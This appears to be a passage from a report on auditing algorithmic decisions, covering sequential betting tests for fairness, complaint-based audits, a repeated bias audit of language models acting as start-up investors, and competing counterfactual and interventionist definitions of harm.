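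*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in software that uses one AI system to grade another's answers. On two datasets where the grader had not changed, a repeated z-test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs. A test of the betting type described below raised them in 3%.

An auditor could make each test stricter than the last, for example by allowing a false alarm rate of 2.5% in the first week, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous week's rate each week after that. The total chance of a false alarm then never exceeds 5%. By the tenth week, however, a disparity would need a *z* above 4 to count, so the auditor could easily miss a problem that began late in the year.

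### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the tool treats the groups differently. In the running example, each round takes one person in need from each group. The difference *d* is 1 if the tool missed only the person in B, −1 if it missed only the person in A, and 0 otherwise. After *t* rounds the stake is

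*K*<sub>t</sub> = (1 + λ<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 + λ<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 + λ<sub>t</sub>*d*<sub>t</sub>).

Here λ is the share of the stake that the auditor bets in each round, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the result. A positive λ is a bet that the tool misses more people in B, and a negative λ is a bet that it misses more in A. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the stake must reach 20.

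With λ fixed at 0.4, the first six rounds might go like this:

| Round | Person in A | Person in B | *d* | Multiply stake by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | Found | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Found | Missed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Found | Missed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | Missed | Found | −1 | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Found | Found | 0 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 6 | Found | Missed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.65 |

If the tool misses both groups equally often, every bet is fair, because gains and losses balance on average whatever the size of the bet. No rule for when to stop can make a series of fair bets profitable, so the average final stake cannot exceed 1. If the stake had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an auditor who stopped as soon as it did would finish with at least 20 in more than 5% of audits and at least zero in the rest. The average would then be above 1, which is impossible. The chance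 of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole audit, however often the auditor looks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this result, called Ville's inequality, in the same way to monitor calibration indefinitely.

If the true miss rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, only B has a miss in 18% of rounds and only A does in 8%. With λ at 0.4, the stake would reach 20 after about 160 rounds on average, though the number would vary widely between audits. According to the bound Chugg and colleagues derive, halving the gap in miss rates makes the expected time to detect it at least four times as long.

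The auditor also loses money on a fixed bet while the tool is fair. After 18 wins and 18 losses at λ = 0.4, the stake would be down to 0.04. If a disparity began then, the auditor would need about twice as many rounds to detect it as someone starting afresh. Chugg and colleagues avoid most of this loss with a rule that starts with no bet, adjusts λ after each result, and never bets more than half the stake. They prove that a disparity that begins late and persists takes about as long to detect, counting from when it begins, as one present from the start. If the disparity disappears again, the test may never detect it.

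In experiments with data on credit, income and insurance, the test stayed within its false alarm limit and usually detected real disparities sooner than repeated ordinary tests with the same false alarm rate. It stayed within the limit even when a fair model was replaced with an unfair one partway through.

The auditor can also set the test to ignore small gaps. To detect only gaps above 5 points, the auditor replaces *d* with *d* − 0.05, runs a second bet in the other direction, and raises the alarm when either stake reaches 40. In this version λ must never be negative, a condition that Chugg and colleagues leave out. If the true gap were zero, a negative λ would win an average of 5% of the amount bet each round, and the stake would eventually set off a false alarm.

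Changes that affect both groups equally don't set off the alarm, because they leave the average difference at zero. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does something similar for loan-risk scores. Its test takes the number of defaults each month as given and examines only which borrowers defaulted, so a recession that raised every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would not count as a fault in the scores.

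The guarantee holds only if the data meet the test's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tried a related test on forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. That test assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is rarely true of such series. The alarm sounded in all 135 runs on unaltered data, but in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption. Chugg and colleagues' test depends on a weaker assumption, that the expected difference is zero in every round if the tool is fair. A clinic could still violate it if staff entered the records of missed patients first for group B but not for group A, because the early rounds would then show a disparity that did not exist.

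Han and Qu recommend testing an alarm on data known to contain no change before relying on it. Each alarm in their system also adjusted the forecasts automatically, and in the worst episode this made the error about twelve times as large. A hospital would be wise to have an alarm start an investigation instead of automatically changing the tool.

### Looking for patterns in complaints

The betting test above requires outcomes for people in both groups, which an outside auditor may not have. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead uses a stream of complaints, with some facts about each person who complained. The auditor also supplies a list of groups, each group's share of the system's users, and a factor β. The test checks whether any group's share of complaints is more than β times its share of users.

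Suppose a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and β is 1.5, so the test checks whether the group files more than 15% of complaints. The test keeps a separate stake for each group. If λ is 0.5, a complaint from the group multiplies its stake by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.15) = 1.425, and a complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.925. If the group files exactly 15% of complaints, gains and losses balance on average. To allow for testing many groups, Dai and colleagues raise the alarm level from 1/α to the number of groups divided by α.

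A group can make more complaints because it suffers more harm or because its members are readier to complain. By Bayes' rule,

share of complaints ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of complaints per harm divided by the average number. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and files 20% of complaints, its relative risk multiplied by its relative reporting is 2. The group suffers twice the average rate of harm if it reports at the average rate, but 1.33 times the average if it files 1.5 times as many complaints per harm. The auditor therefore has to assume an upper limit on relative reporting. For example, if no group reports at more than 1.25 times the average rate, a group flagged at β = 1.75 has a relative risk of at least 1.4.

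This limit protects against false accusations, but it doesn't help a group that seldom complains. If people in a group suffer twice the average harm but file half as many complaints per harm, their share of complaints matches their share of users, and the test will probably never flag them. People may also not know they have a reason to complain. A patient the hospital's tool missed would usually not know the tool existed.

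Dai and colleagues tested the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and a false alarm limit of 10%, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Studies that identified young men as the group most at risk came later. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas a regulator in early 2021 would have had to learn to do so from doctors' case reports.

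The mortgage data were real 2019 lending decisions from three large lenders, but the complaints had to be simulated. A refusal counted as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. The table shows averages over 100 random orderings of the complaints, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

| Who complains | Complaints before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Complaints before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
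|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups did suffer more refusals that counted as harms than average, even when most complaints came from people whose refusals did not. A version of the z-test that is accurate only for large samples was quicker but less reliable. At β = 1.6, when people with high debts complained most, the groups this test flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it, because a high β can delay the alarm by thousands of complaints.

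Few AI systems could supply such data today. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that public systems for collecting and analysing individual reports about AI are not widely used.

### A repeated audit of language models

A company that rents a language model over the internet may not know when the model changes. Facchini studied this by asking models from five providers to act as an investor and decide whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. The audit made 248,400 calls to the models over three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

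In each comparison, the business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a sex and one of six origins. Half the profiles listed Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the others listed a less prestigious university in the same country. Facchini measured the advantage of an elite university as the difference in average investment between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts (Cohen's *d*). By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small. Facchini uses the effect only to find out how long an audit result lasts, and does not claim that favouring elite universities is unfair.

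Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The model's name and the prompts were the same, but the elite advantage had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 (about €17,000 to €13,000). A 0.30 advantage for French names over White American names had disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured gave a p-value of 0.005, good evidence that something had changed.

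The evidence about any single effect is weaker. Thousands of calls that reuse 36 names provide little information about how a model would treat other names. When Facchini treated the names as the units of evidence and corrected for testing nine effects, no individual change was significant. But an equivalence test showed that the elite advantage had changed by less than 0.2.

It is also unclear how much an unchanged model varies between runs. When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, the advantage in GPT-4.1 went from 0.37 to 0.38. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 it rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name stayed the same. That was a larger change than GPT-4.1 had shown in a year, and it remained significant at the level of names. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether the rise was a lasting change or ordinary variation. Several runs close together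 on each date would have helped to distinguish the two.

The next table compares each provider's older model with its successor.

| Provider | Elite advantage (*d*), older model | Successor | Difference in average investment, older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
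| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs, but the change in the elite advantage was significant only for DeepSeek after correction for all the tests. Facchini ran both OpenAI models on the same day. The runs in the other comparisons were a year apart, so those comparisons cannot separate the effect of a new model from the effects of anything else that changed in that time.

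The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Mistral's *d* more than doubled while the difference in euros fell, because the new model's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. But an auditor who looked only at founders who received money would have recorded an improvement, because the difference in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403.

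The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches after correction for multiple tests. But the size of the advantage varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in most models. A fund could therefore expect a new model to favour elite founders, but it could not reuse the figure from an old audit for the new model, or even for a different kind of business.

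Facchini argues that a system should be audited again whenever its model changes, whereas New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of the promised six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one model to a newer one and disclosed this in its online changelog. Facchini wants every response to be labeled with the model that produced it, and advises companies to keep their test prompts and to audit both the funding decision and the amount.

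Asking for a fixed version of a model would help, but *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 language models, found that only five offered a dated version. Even a dated version may not behave consistently, since OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. An audit triggered by announcements would miss such changes. A fund could catch some of them by running a fixed set of founder profiles every week and applying a betting test to the results. The elite advantage was there from the start, so the fund would have to bet that the size of the advantage had moved from the audited figure by more than a set tolerance.

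## When a decision has harmed someone

An audit can show that a tool misses people in need twice as often in one group as in another, but not that those misses harmed anybody. In the running example, the tool missed 100 people in group B. One of them might have gone into hospital with heart failure that a nurse on the programme would have caught. Another might have received equivalent care from her own doctor, and a third might have become just as ill on the programme. The tool made an error in all three cases, because it was meant to flag people in need, but the error harmed only the first person.

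According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Identifying harm therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians have formalized this idea in two ways. One definition compares the same person's outcomes with and without the action, and the other compares the average outcomes for people like her.

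### Two definitions

Let *Y*(1) be what happens to a person under the decision in question and *Y*(0) what happens under the alternative. Let *u* be the utility of an outcome, a number for how good it is for that person (the opposite of a loss). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, give definitions that amount to these:

- *Counterfactual harm* occurs if *u*(*Y*(1)) < *u*(*Y*(0)). The person ends up worse off than the same person would have been under the alternative.
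- *Interventionist harm* occurs if E[*u*(*Y*(1)) | *L*] < E[*u*(*Y*(0)) | *L*]. Here E stands for an average and *L* for the person's relevant features, so people with those features do worse on average under the decision than under the alternative.

The first definition includes an outcome that nobody can observe, because each person gets only one of the two decisions. An experiment can estimate both averages in the second definition. A person's relevant features are the recorded facts for which the analyst knows which option does better on average.

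Suppose a hospital changes its policy for choosing treatments, and the recovery rate rises from 50% to 80%. Half the patients have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form.

| Patients | Recover under old policy | Recover under new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 90% |
| Severe | 5% | 70% |
| Everyone | 50% | 80% |

If the hospital has no record of severity, the new policy does no interventionist harm, because 80% is more than 50%. If the hospital does record severity, the policy does interventionist harm to every mild patient, including the 90% who recover. Counterfactual harm happens only to patients who fail to recover under the new policy and would have recovered under the old one, whatever the hospital recorded. A hospital can therefore remove interventionist harm from its figures by recording less about its patients, which is a serious drawback if the hospital also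 reports those figures.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues argue for the counterfactual definition of harm using an invented disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 also saves 80%, but it kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. They state, without citing a survey, that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

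Their measure compares each outcome with the result of a *default action*:

harm = the average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual one).

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, this is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the default action. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived the disease, so it harms 10%. (This assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have survived untreated and those who would not.)

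Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way, as the average gain over the default. Treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 benefits 40% and harms 10%. Benefit minus harm is 30 points for both, which is also the difference in survival between treated and untreated patients. They prove that the difference in average utility always equals benefit minus harm. An average can't distinguish the two treatments because treatment 2's ten points of extra benefit cancel its ten points of harm.

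Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 is less harmful but calculate that it harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The first of their two changes is to compare each treatment with every other available option, not only with no treatment. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die of the disease, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, or 16% of all patients. This change alone also gives 16% for treatment 2, because treatment 1 would have saved 80% of the people whom treatment 2 kills.

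The remaining 4% would die under any of the three options. Under treatment 1 they die of the disease, and under treatment 2 the drug kills them first. Richens and colleagues use the ordinary "but for" test of causation, under which the drug makes no difference to these patients. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition of cause, which lets them hold some facts fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. If they hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill these patients, the patients would have lived without the drug, so the drug counts as the cause of death.

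| Compared with | Notion of cause | Treatment 1 harms | Treatment 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | "But for" | 0% | 10% |
| Any other option | "But for" | 16% | 16% |
| Any other option | Broader definition | 16% | 20% |

Their definition has one more ingredient, a *default utility* *d*, which is the level a person can reasonably expect. If a decision causes an outcome with utility *u*, and another option would have led to *u*′, the amount of harm is

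max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*).

Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a diner whose bill is $100, in a place where the usual tip is 20%. If she has $30 left for a tip and leaves $20, she does not harm the waiter, although she could have given more. If she has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm corresponds to the $4 she held back, not the $19 by which she fell short of the usual tip. In the medical example, they set the default at a cure, so every death that a treatment causes counts in full.

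### Choosing the default

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. By that measure, leaving all the patients untreated, so that half of them die, would be less harmful than giving them treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that any action is harmless compared with itself. If a doctor neglects a duty to give treatment 1, the sensible default is treatment 1. Leaving patients untreated then harms the 30% who die but whom treatment 1 would have cured.

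This reply is fair, but it means someone must decide what the doctor owed the patient before calculating the harm. Richens and colleagues accept this. In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is just a friend, she has failed to benefit him, but if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him, even though he ends up without clubs in both cases.

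They also have a good objection to the broader notion of cause. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried to help, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The second sharpshooter did not fire, and if one holds that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harms the soldier, although the officer could not have saved him.

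The "but for" test has the opposite weakness. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Alice's theft leaves Bob no worse off than he would have been. Richens and colleagues handle this by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's action and ignoring its effect on Eve. In other cases they use the total effect, and the analyst has to judge which is appropriate. Neither team's method removes the need for judgement, so a figure for counterfactual harm means little unless the analyst states the baseline. When a tool replaces an older procedure, that procedure is usually a reasonable baseline.

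Once someone has chosen a baseline, they can also give harm more weight than benefit. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to harm. They applied this to doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model fitted to trial data. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They report that a lower dose could cut harm by 90% while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared without the drug. Researchers can't check those assumptions with a trial that gives each patient one dose.

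They also prove that no objective based only on observable outcomes can reliably avoid harm. For any such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising it will mean choosing an option with more counterfactual harm and no more average utility than another. The theorem requires only that outcomes matter enough to the person for the best choice to depend on them. The result should worry a designer only if counterfactual harm is worth avoiding in its own right, which the other side disputes.

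### Why data do not settle the figure

In the earlier example, a new policy raised recovery from 50% to 80%. Suppose the hospital has no information about severity. Let *h* be the share of patients harmed by the new policy, meaning those who would recover under the old policy but not under the new one. The two recovery rates fix the totals in this table, and *h* then determines the other entries.

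| | Would recover under old policy | Would not recover under old policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover under new policy | 50% − *h* | 30% + *h* | 80% |
| Would not recover under new policy | *h* | 20% − *h* | 20% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so *h* lies between 0 and 20%. At one extreme, the policy saves 30% of patients and harms nobody. At the other, it saves 50% and harms 20%. If *q* is the old recovery rate and *p* the new one, the general rule is

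max(0, *q* − *p*) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*q*, 1 − *p*).

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive equivalent bounds. More patients would not narrow them, because even a perfect trial reveals only *p* and *q*. For example, both treatments for the invented disease raise survival from 50% to 80%, so trials of the two would give identical results, although one harms nobody and the other harms 10%. The 10% figure depends on an assumption about the allergy. If only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if only patients who would have survived had it, treatment 2 would harm 20%.

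Better records can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible bounds and notes that they become tighter the more finely an analyst can divide people by recorded characteristics. Applied separately to the two groups, the rule gives 5% to 10% harmed among patients with mild disease and 0 to 5% among those with severe disease. The range for everyone is then 2.5% to 7.5%, instead of 0 to 20%. The hospital can also see that it should keep the old policy for mild patients.

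Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, in *Personalized decision making* (2023), combine a trial with records of what people chose for themselves. In their example, 49% of men recover if the trial assigns them to treatment and 21% if it does not, so from the trial alone, the share harmed by treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose treatment and 30% decline it, and 70% of each group recover. The men who choose treatment and recover are 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That equals the recovery rate when the trial treats everybody, so none of the men who decline treatment would recover if given it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose treatment would recover without it. Treatment would therefore harm the men who decline it and recover, who are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men.

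| Men | Share of all men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would decline treatment | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All men | 100% | 49% | 21% |

Treatment therefore harms exactly 21% of men, all of whom would have declined it. The answer is exact only because each group is certain to die under one of the options. With less extreme records, Dawid and Senn find a range of 0 to 12%. The method also requires that men in the trial resemble men outside it. Dawid and Senn doubt that this is ever quite true, and cite a large arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which patients on the same drug had different results in each part.

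The remaining option is to assume something about how each patient's outcomes under the two policies are related. One common assumption is that healthier patients do better under both policies. A stronger one is that the new policy never makes anyone worse off. This makes the number of people harmed exactly zero, but it assumes the answer to the question the analyst set out to study.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) compares a strong assumption of this kind with a weaker one. The paper's software gives an expert, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, a short list of possible answers to choose from and allows no other answer. The software harms someone when the expert would have been right without the list but is wrong with it.

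Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the software's list omits the correct answer in 5 of those 80. The list contains the correct answer in 15 of the 20 cases the doctor gets wrong. If removing wrong answers from a list never turns a correct choice into an incorrect one, the software harms exactly 5 patients in 100. Nobody can test that assumption, because it concerns what the same doctor would have done with a different list. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that shorter lists are at least as easy to choose from on average. Under that assumption, the software harms between 5 and 20 patients in 100. Hospitals could calculate both results before using the software on any patient, and for a medical tool the range seems safer to report.

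### When pairwise comparisons run in a circle

So far, every outcome has been either good or bad. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing options by the number of people harmed can mislead when outcomes have several grades. They consider three hypothetical options for a patient with latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that has not yet become active disease. Each outcome's utility is its rank, counting up from the worst.

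| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | | |
| TB that resists strong antibiotics | 2 | | 1/2 | |
| TB that resists weak antibiotics | 3 | | | 5/6 |
| Latent TB | 4 | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | | | 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm only the patients who develop resistant TB and would otherwise have had latent TB. These patients make up at most half of the total, and at least a third even if everyone who would have died untreated develops resistance. The antibiotics therefore harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and benefit the rest, so they do at least as well as no treatment.

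Comparing weak antibiotics with strong ones in the same way gives the same range, so a doctor who wants to harm as few patients as possible would switch again, to weak antibiotics. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so two apparently sensible changes have led the doctor to an option that is worse for most patients than doing nothing.

Average utility is 3.5 for all three options (for no treatment, 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 4 = 3.5), so by the interventionist definition none is harmful compared with any other. Comparing averages can never make A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, because each option has a single average. Sawant and Stensrud consider this a strong reason to prefer averages.

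A defender of counterfactual harm could reply that the circle depends on counting how many people each option harms while ignoring by how much, and on changing the baseline at each step. If the baseline were always no treatment, strong antibiotics would harm at most 1/2 of patients and weak ones at least 2/3, and the ranking would be consistent. Richens and colleagues' measure accounts for the size of each harm and keeps one default, so it also gives each option a single score. But in medicine the baseline does change. Once strong antibiotics become standard care, researchers compare the next drug with them.

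The defender could also deny that harm has to be transitive, meaning that if B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, then C must be less harmful than A. Transitivity is a standard requirement for rational preferences, but "harms fewer people than" compares two options at a time, and such comparisons can form a cycle, just as three sports teams can each usually beat one of the others. A regulator who only has to compare a new drug with the current one may not need a full ranking, but a doctor choosing among all three options does, so this reply does not help the doctor.

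Some circles also appear only because the description of an option changes between comparisons. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that one early death seems worse than five million headaches, that the headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that this risk seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues point out that he describes the risk as an ordinary drive to buy medicine in one comparison and as poisonous gas in the other. People treat the familiar risk as almost nothing and exaggerate the frightening one, so these are two different cases. The tuberculosis example avoids this problem because its outcomes and probabilities stay the same.

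One difficulty with the interventionist definition is that somebody has to choose the utility scale. The figure of 3.5 is based on a scale that values moving from death to resistant TB exactly as much as avoiding the side effects of a cure, and few patients would agree with that. Sawant and Stensrud try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order.

| Utilities, from worst outcome to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
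|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The second scale favours strong antibiotics and the third favours no treatment. For any ranking of the three options, there is a scale that would produce it. An average utility is consistent once someone has chosen the scale, but a hospital that reports that a treatment does no interventionist harm should also report the scale and who chose it.

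### The statisticians' dispute

The argument over the two definitions grew out of an approach that Mueller and Pearl set out in a blog post in April 2020 and a technical report in 2022. They propose that doctors consider the share of patients a treatment benefits and the share it harms, not just the difference between the two. Dawid and Senn replied in January 2023 that this was "dangerously misguided". They argue that it makes little sense to speak of what would have happened to a particular patient unless the world is completely deterministic, and that even then doctors can act only on what they know.

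Dawid and Senn's main objection is ethical. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a male patient about whom the doctor knows nothing else has a 49% chance of recovery if treated and 21% if not. But suppose the doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the share who benefit must be more than three times the share harmed. Treatment benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. Three times 21% is 63%, so the doctor would leave every man untreated, and fewer than half as many would recover. Dawid and Senn chose the factor of three themselves, but they note that the 2020 blog post made a parallel argument with a factor of two. Beckers and colleagues point out that Dawid and Senn's own rule is the special case in which harm and benefit have equal weight.

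Sarvet and Stensrud joined the argument in February 2023 with a more moderate paper. They point out that withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving a drug to someone it would save. To count the first for more, one has to regard giving a drug as an action and withholding it as a mere omission. They also argue that medicine does not normally understand harm in the counterfactual way. Doctors may prescribe a second drug if trials show that it works as well as the first on average, even though some patients would have done better on the first. Medical ethics requires "due care", and a doctor who follows the averages has met that standard.

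In a later interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called Pearl's counterfactual analysis of whom to treat "utterly meaningless" and worried that counterfactual definitions of algorithmic fairness might become established too.

Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud in a commentary the same year, arguing that good decisions require counterfactuals. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which are indispensable even for solving problems about real quantities. An analyst who looked only at the trial's averages would see that treatment raises men's recovery by 28 points, but not that it kills 21% of them.

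In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that Mueller and Pearl gave the counterfactual analysis more data than the interventionist one. The records that reveal the 21% also show who those men are. Among men who would decline treatment, recovery is 70% without it and zero with it, a very large interventionist harm. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that if an analyst can properly combine a trial with records of people's own choices, the data establish that some counterfactual harm exists exactly when they establish interventionist harm among either those who would choose the treatment or those who would decline it.

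The rejoinder seems right about this example. If doctors let men choose, 70% recover, compared with 49% if they treat everybody. Anyone who accepts the data should want to ask patients what they prefer, whichever definition of harm they use. But the proof concerns only whether the data establish that some harm exists. The two sides can still disagree about how much harm there is, and about what to do for an unconscious patient whose preference nobody knows. If the only evidence is that recovery rises from 50% to 80%, neither method detects any harm, even if the treatment is the one that kills a fifth of its patients.

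### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to a woman who wanted to buy a delivery van. Of every 100 applicants with records like hers, 80 would repay the loan and end up better off by 10 units of utility, while 20 would default and end up worse off by 30. A refusal leaves an applicant's utility unchanged.

With the loan, the average applicant of this kind gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units. The refusal therefore does interventionist harm equally to all 100, including the 20 whom the loan would have ruined. Suppose the bank then learns that the woman's income is irregular and that only 60% of such applicants repay. The average becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 units, so the same refusal no longer counts as interventionist harm.

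By the counterfactual definition, the extra information doesn't change whether the bank harmed her. If she would have repaid, the refusal left her 10 units worse off, and if she would have defaulted, it spared her a loss of 30. Nobody will ever know which, because she has no loan to repay. But the bank could find out what share of such applicants it harms by lending to a random sample of them. The bounds on that share narrow to a single figure when the result of one option is known in advance, as it is here, because a refusal always leaves people at zero. If 80% of the sample repaid, refusing all such applicants would harm 80% of them.

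Both answers also depend on what the refusal is compared with. If another bank would lend to her the next day on the same terms, the refusal did her almost no harm. If a loan officer would have refused her even if the algorithm hadn't, the algorithm made no difference by the "but for" test, though its refusal could still count as a harm under the broader notion of cause. A bank might also argue that it owes nobody a loan, so the default is no loan and a refusal can't harm anyone. That argument is plausible for a stranger who walks in off the street, but much less so if the bank advertised its criteria and she met them, which puts her in the position of the customer who had already paid for his golf clubs.

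### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Suppose the bank refused her a loan because of her ethnicity, and a rival then gave her a cheaper one. She is better off than if the first bank had accepted her, so the refusal did not harm her under either definition, but most people would say that the first bank treated her unjustly.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, describe a similar case in hiring. A company's algorithm rejects a job seeker because they belong to a protected group, but the job seeker disliked the company and happily accepts a job elsewhere. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, Diberardino and colleagues define a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as morally indefensible treatment. The company therefore wronged the job seeker without necessarily harming them. People can also be harmed without being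 wronged. When software correctly calculates a cancer patient's radiation dose, the treatment damages the patient's body but wrongs no one, and a justified redundancy can harm an employee badly.

They extend the idea to the hospital tool that used spending in place of need, arguing that it wronged even the White patients who gained from it, because the whole system was unjust. This is less convincing, because it is hard to see what complaint those patients have on their own behalf. A definition that counts everyone in the system as wronged also can't identify the people the hospital owes something to.

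Disrespect is a more common case. A benefits office might send a letter implying fraud to every household its model flags, then find nothing wrong and pay each one in full and on time. A measure based on money or health would show no loss. Feinberg classed many unpleasant experiences as hurts and offences, which become harms only if they impede a person's interests. By that test, the letter would harm someone it frightened into giving up a benefit, but might not harm someone it only insulted.

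An analyst could include such treatment in a harm measure by giving it a utility of its own. People care about being treated with respect, and a measure that leaves it out gives an institution no reason to improve its letters. But gains elsewhere can outweigh any loss in a total. If refusing someone because of their ethnicity counts as a loss of 5, a bank could justify it with a gain of 6. Diberardino and colleagues hold that nobody should build a system that they can reasonably expect to wrong people, and a rule like that can't be expressed as a loss to weigh against gains. It seems better to put insulting letters into the harm measure, where an office can weigh them against the cost of checking files more carefully, and to count discriminatory refusals separately, with a limit of zero.

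## Expected harm and other ways to summarise risk

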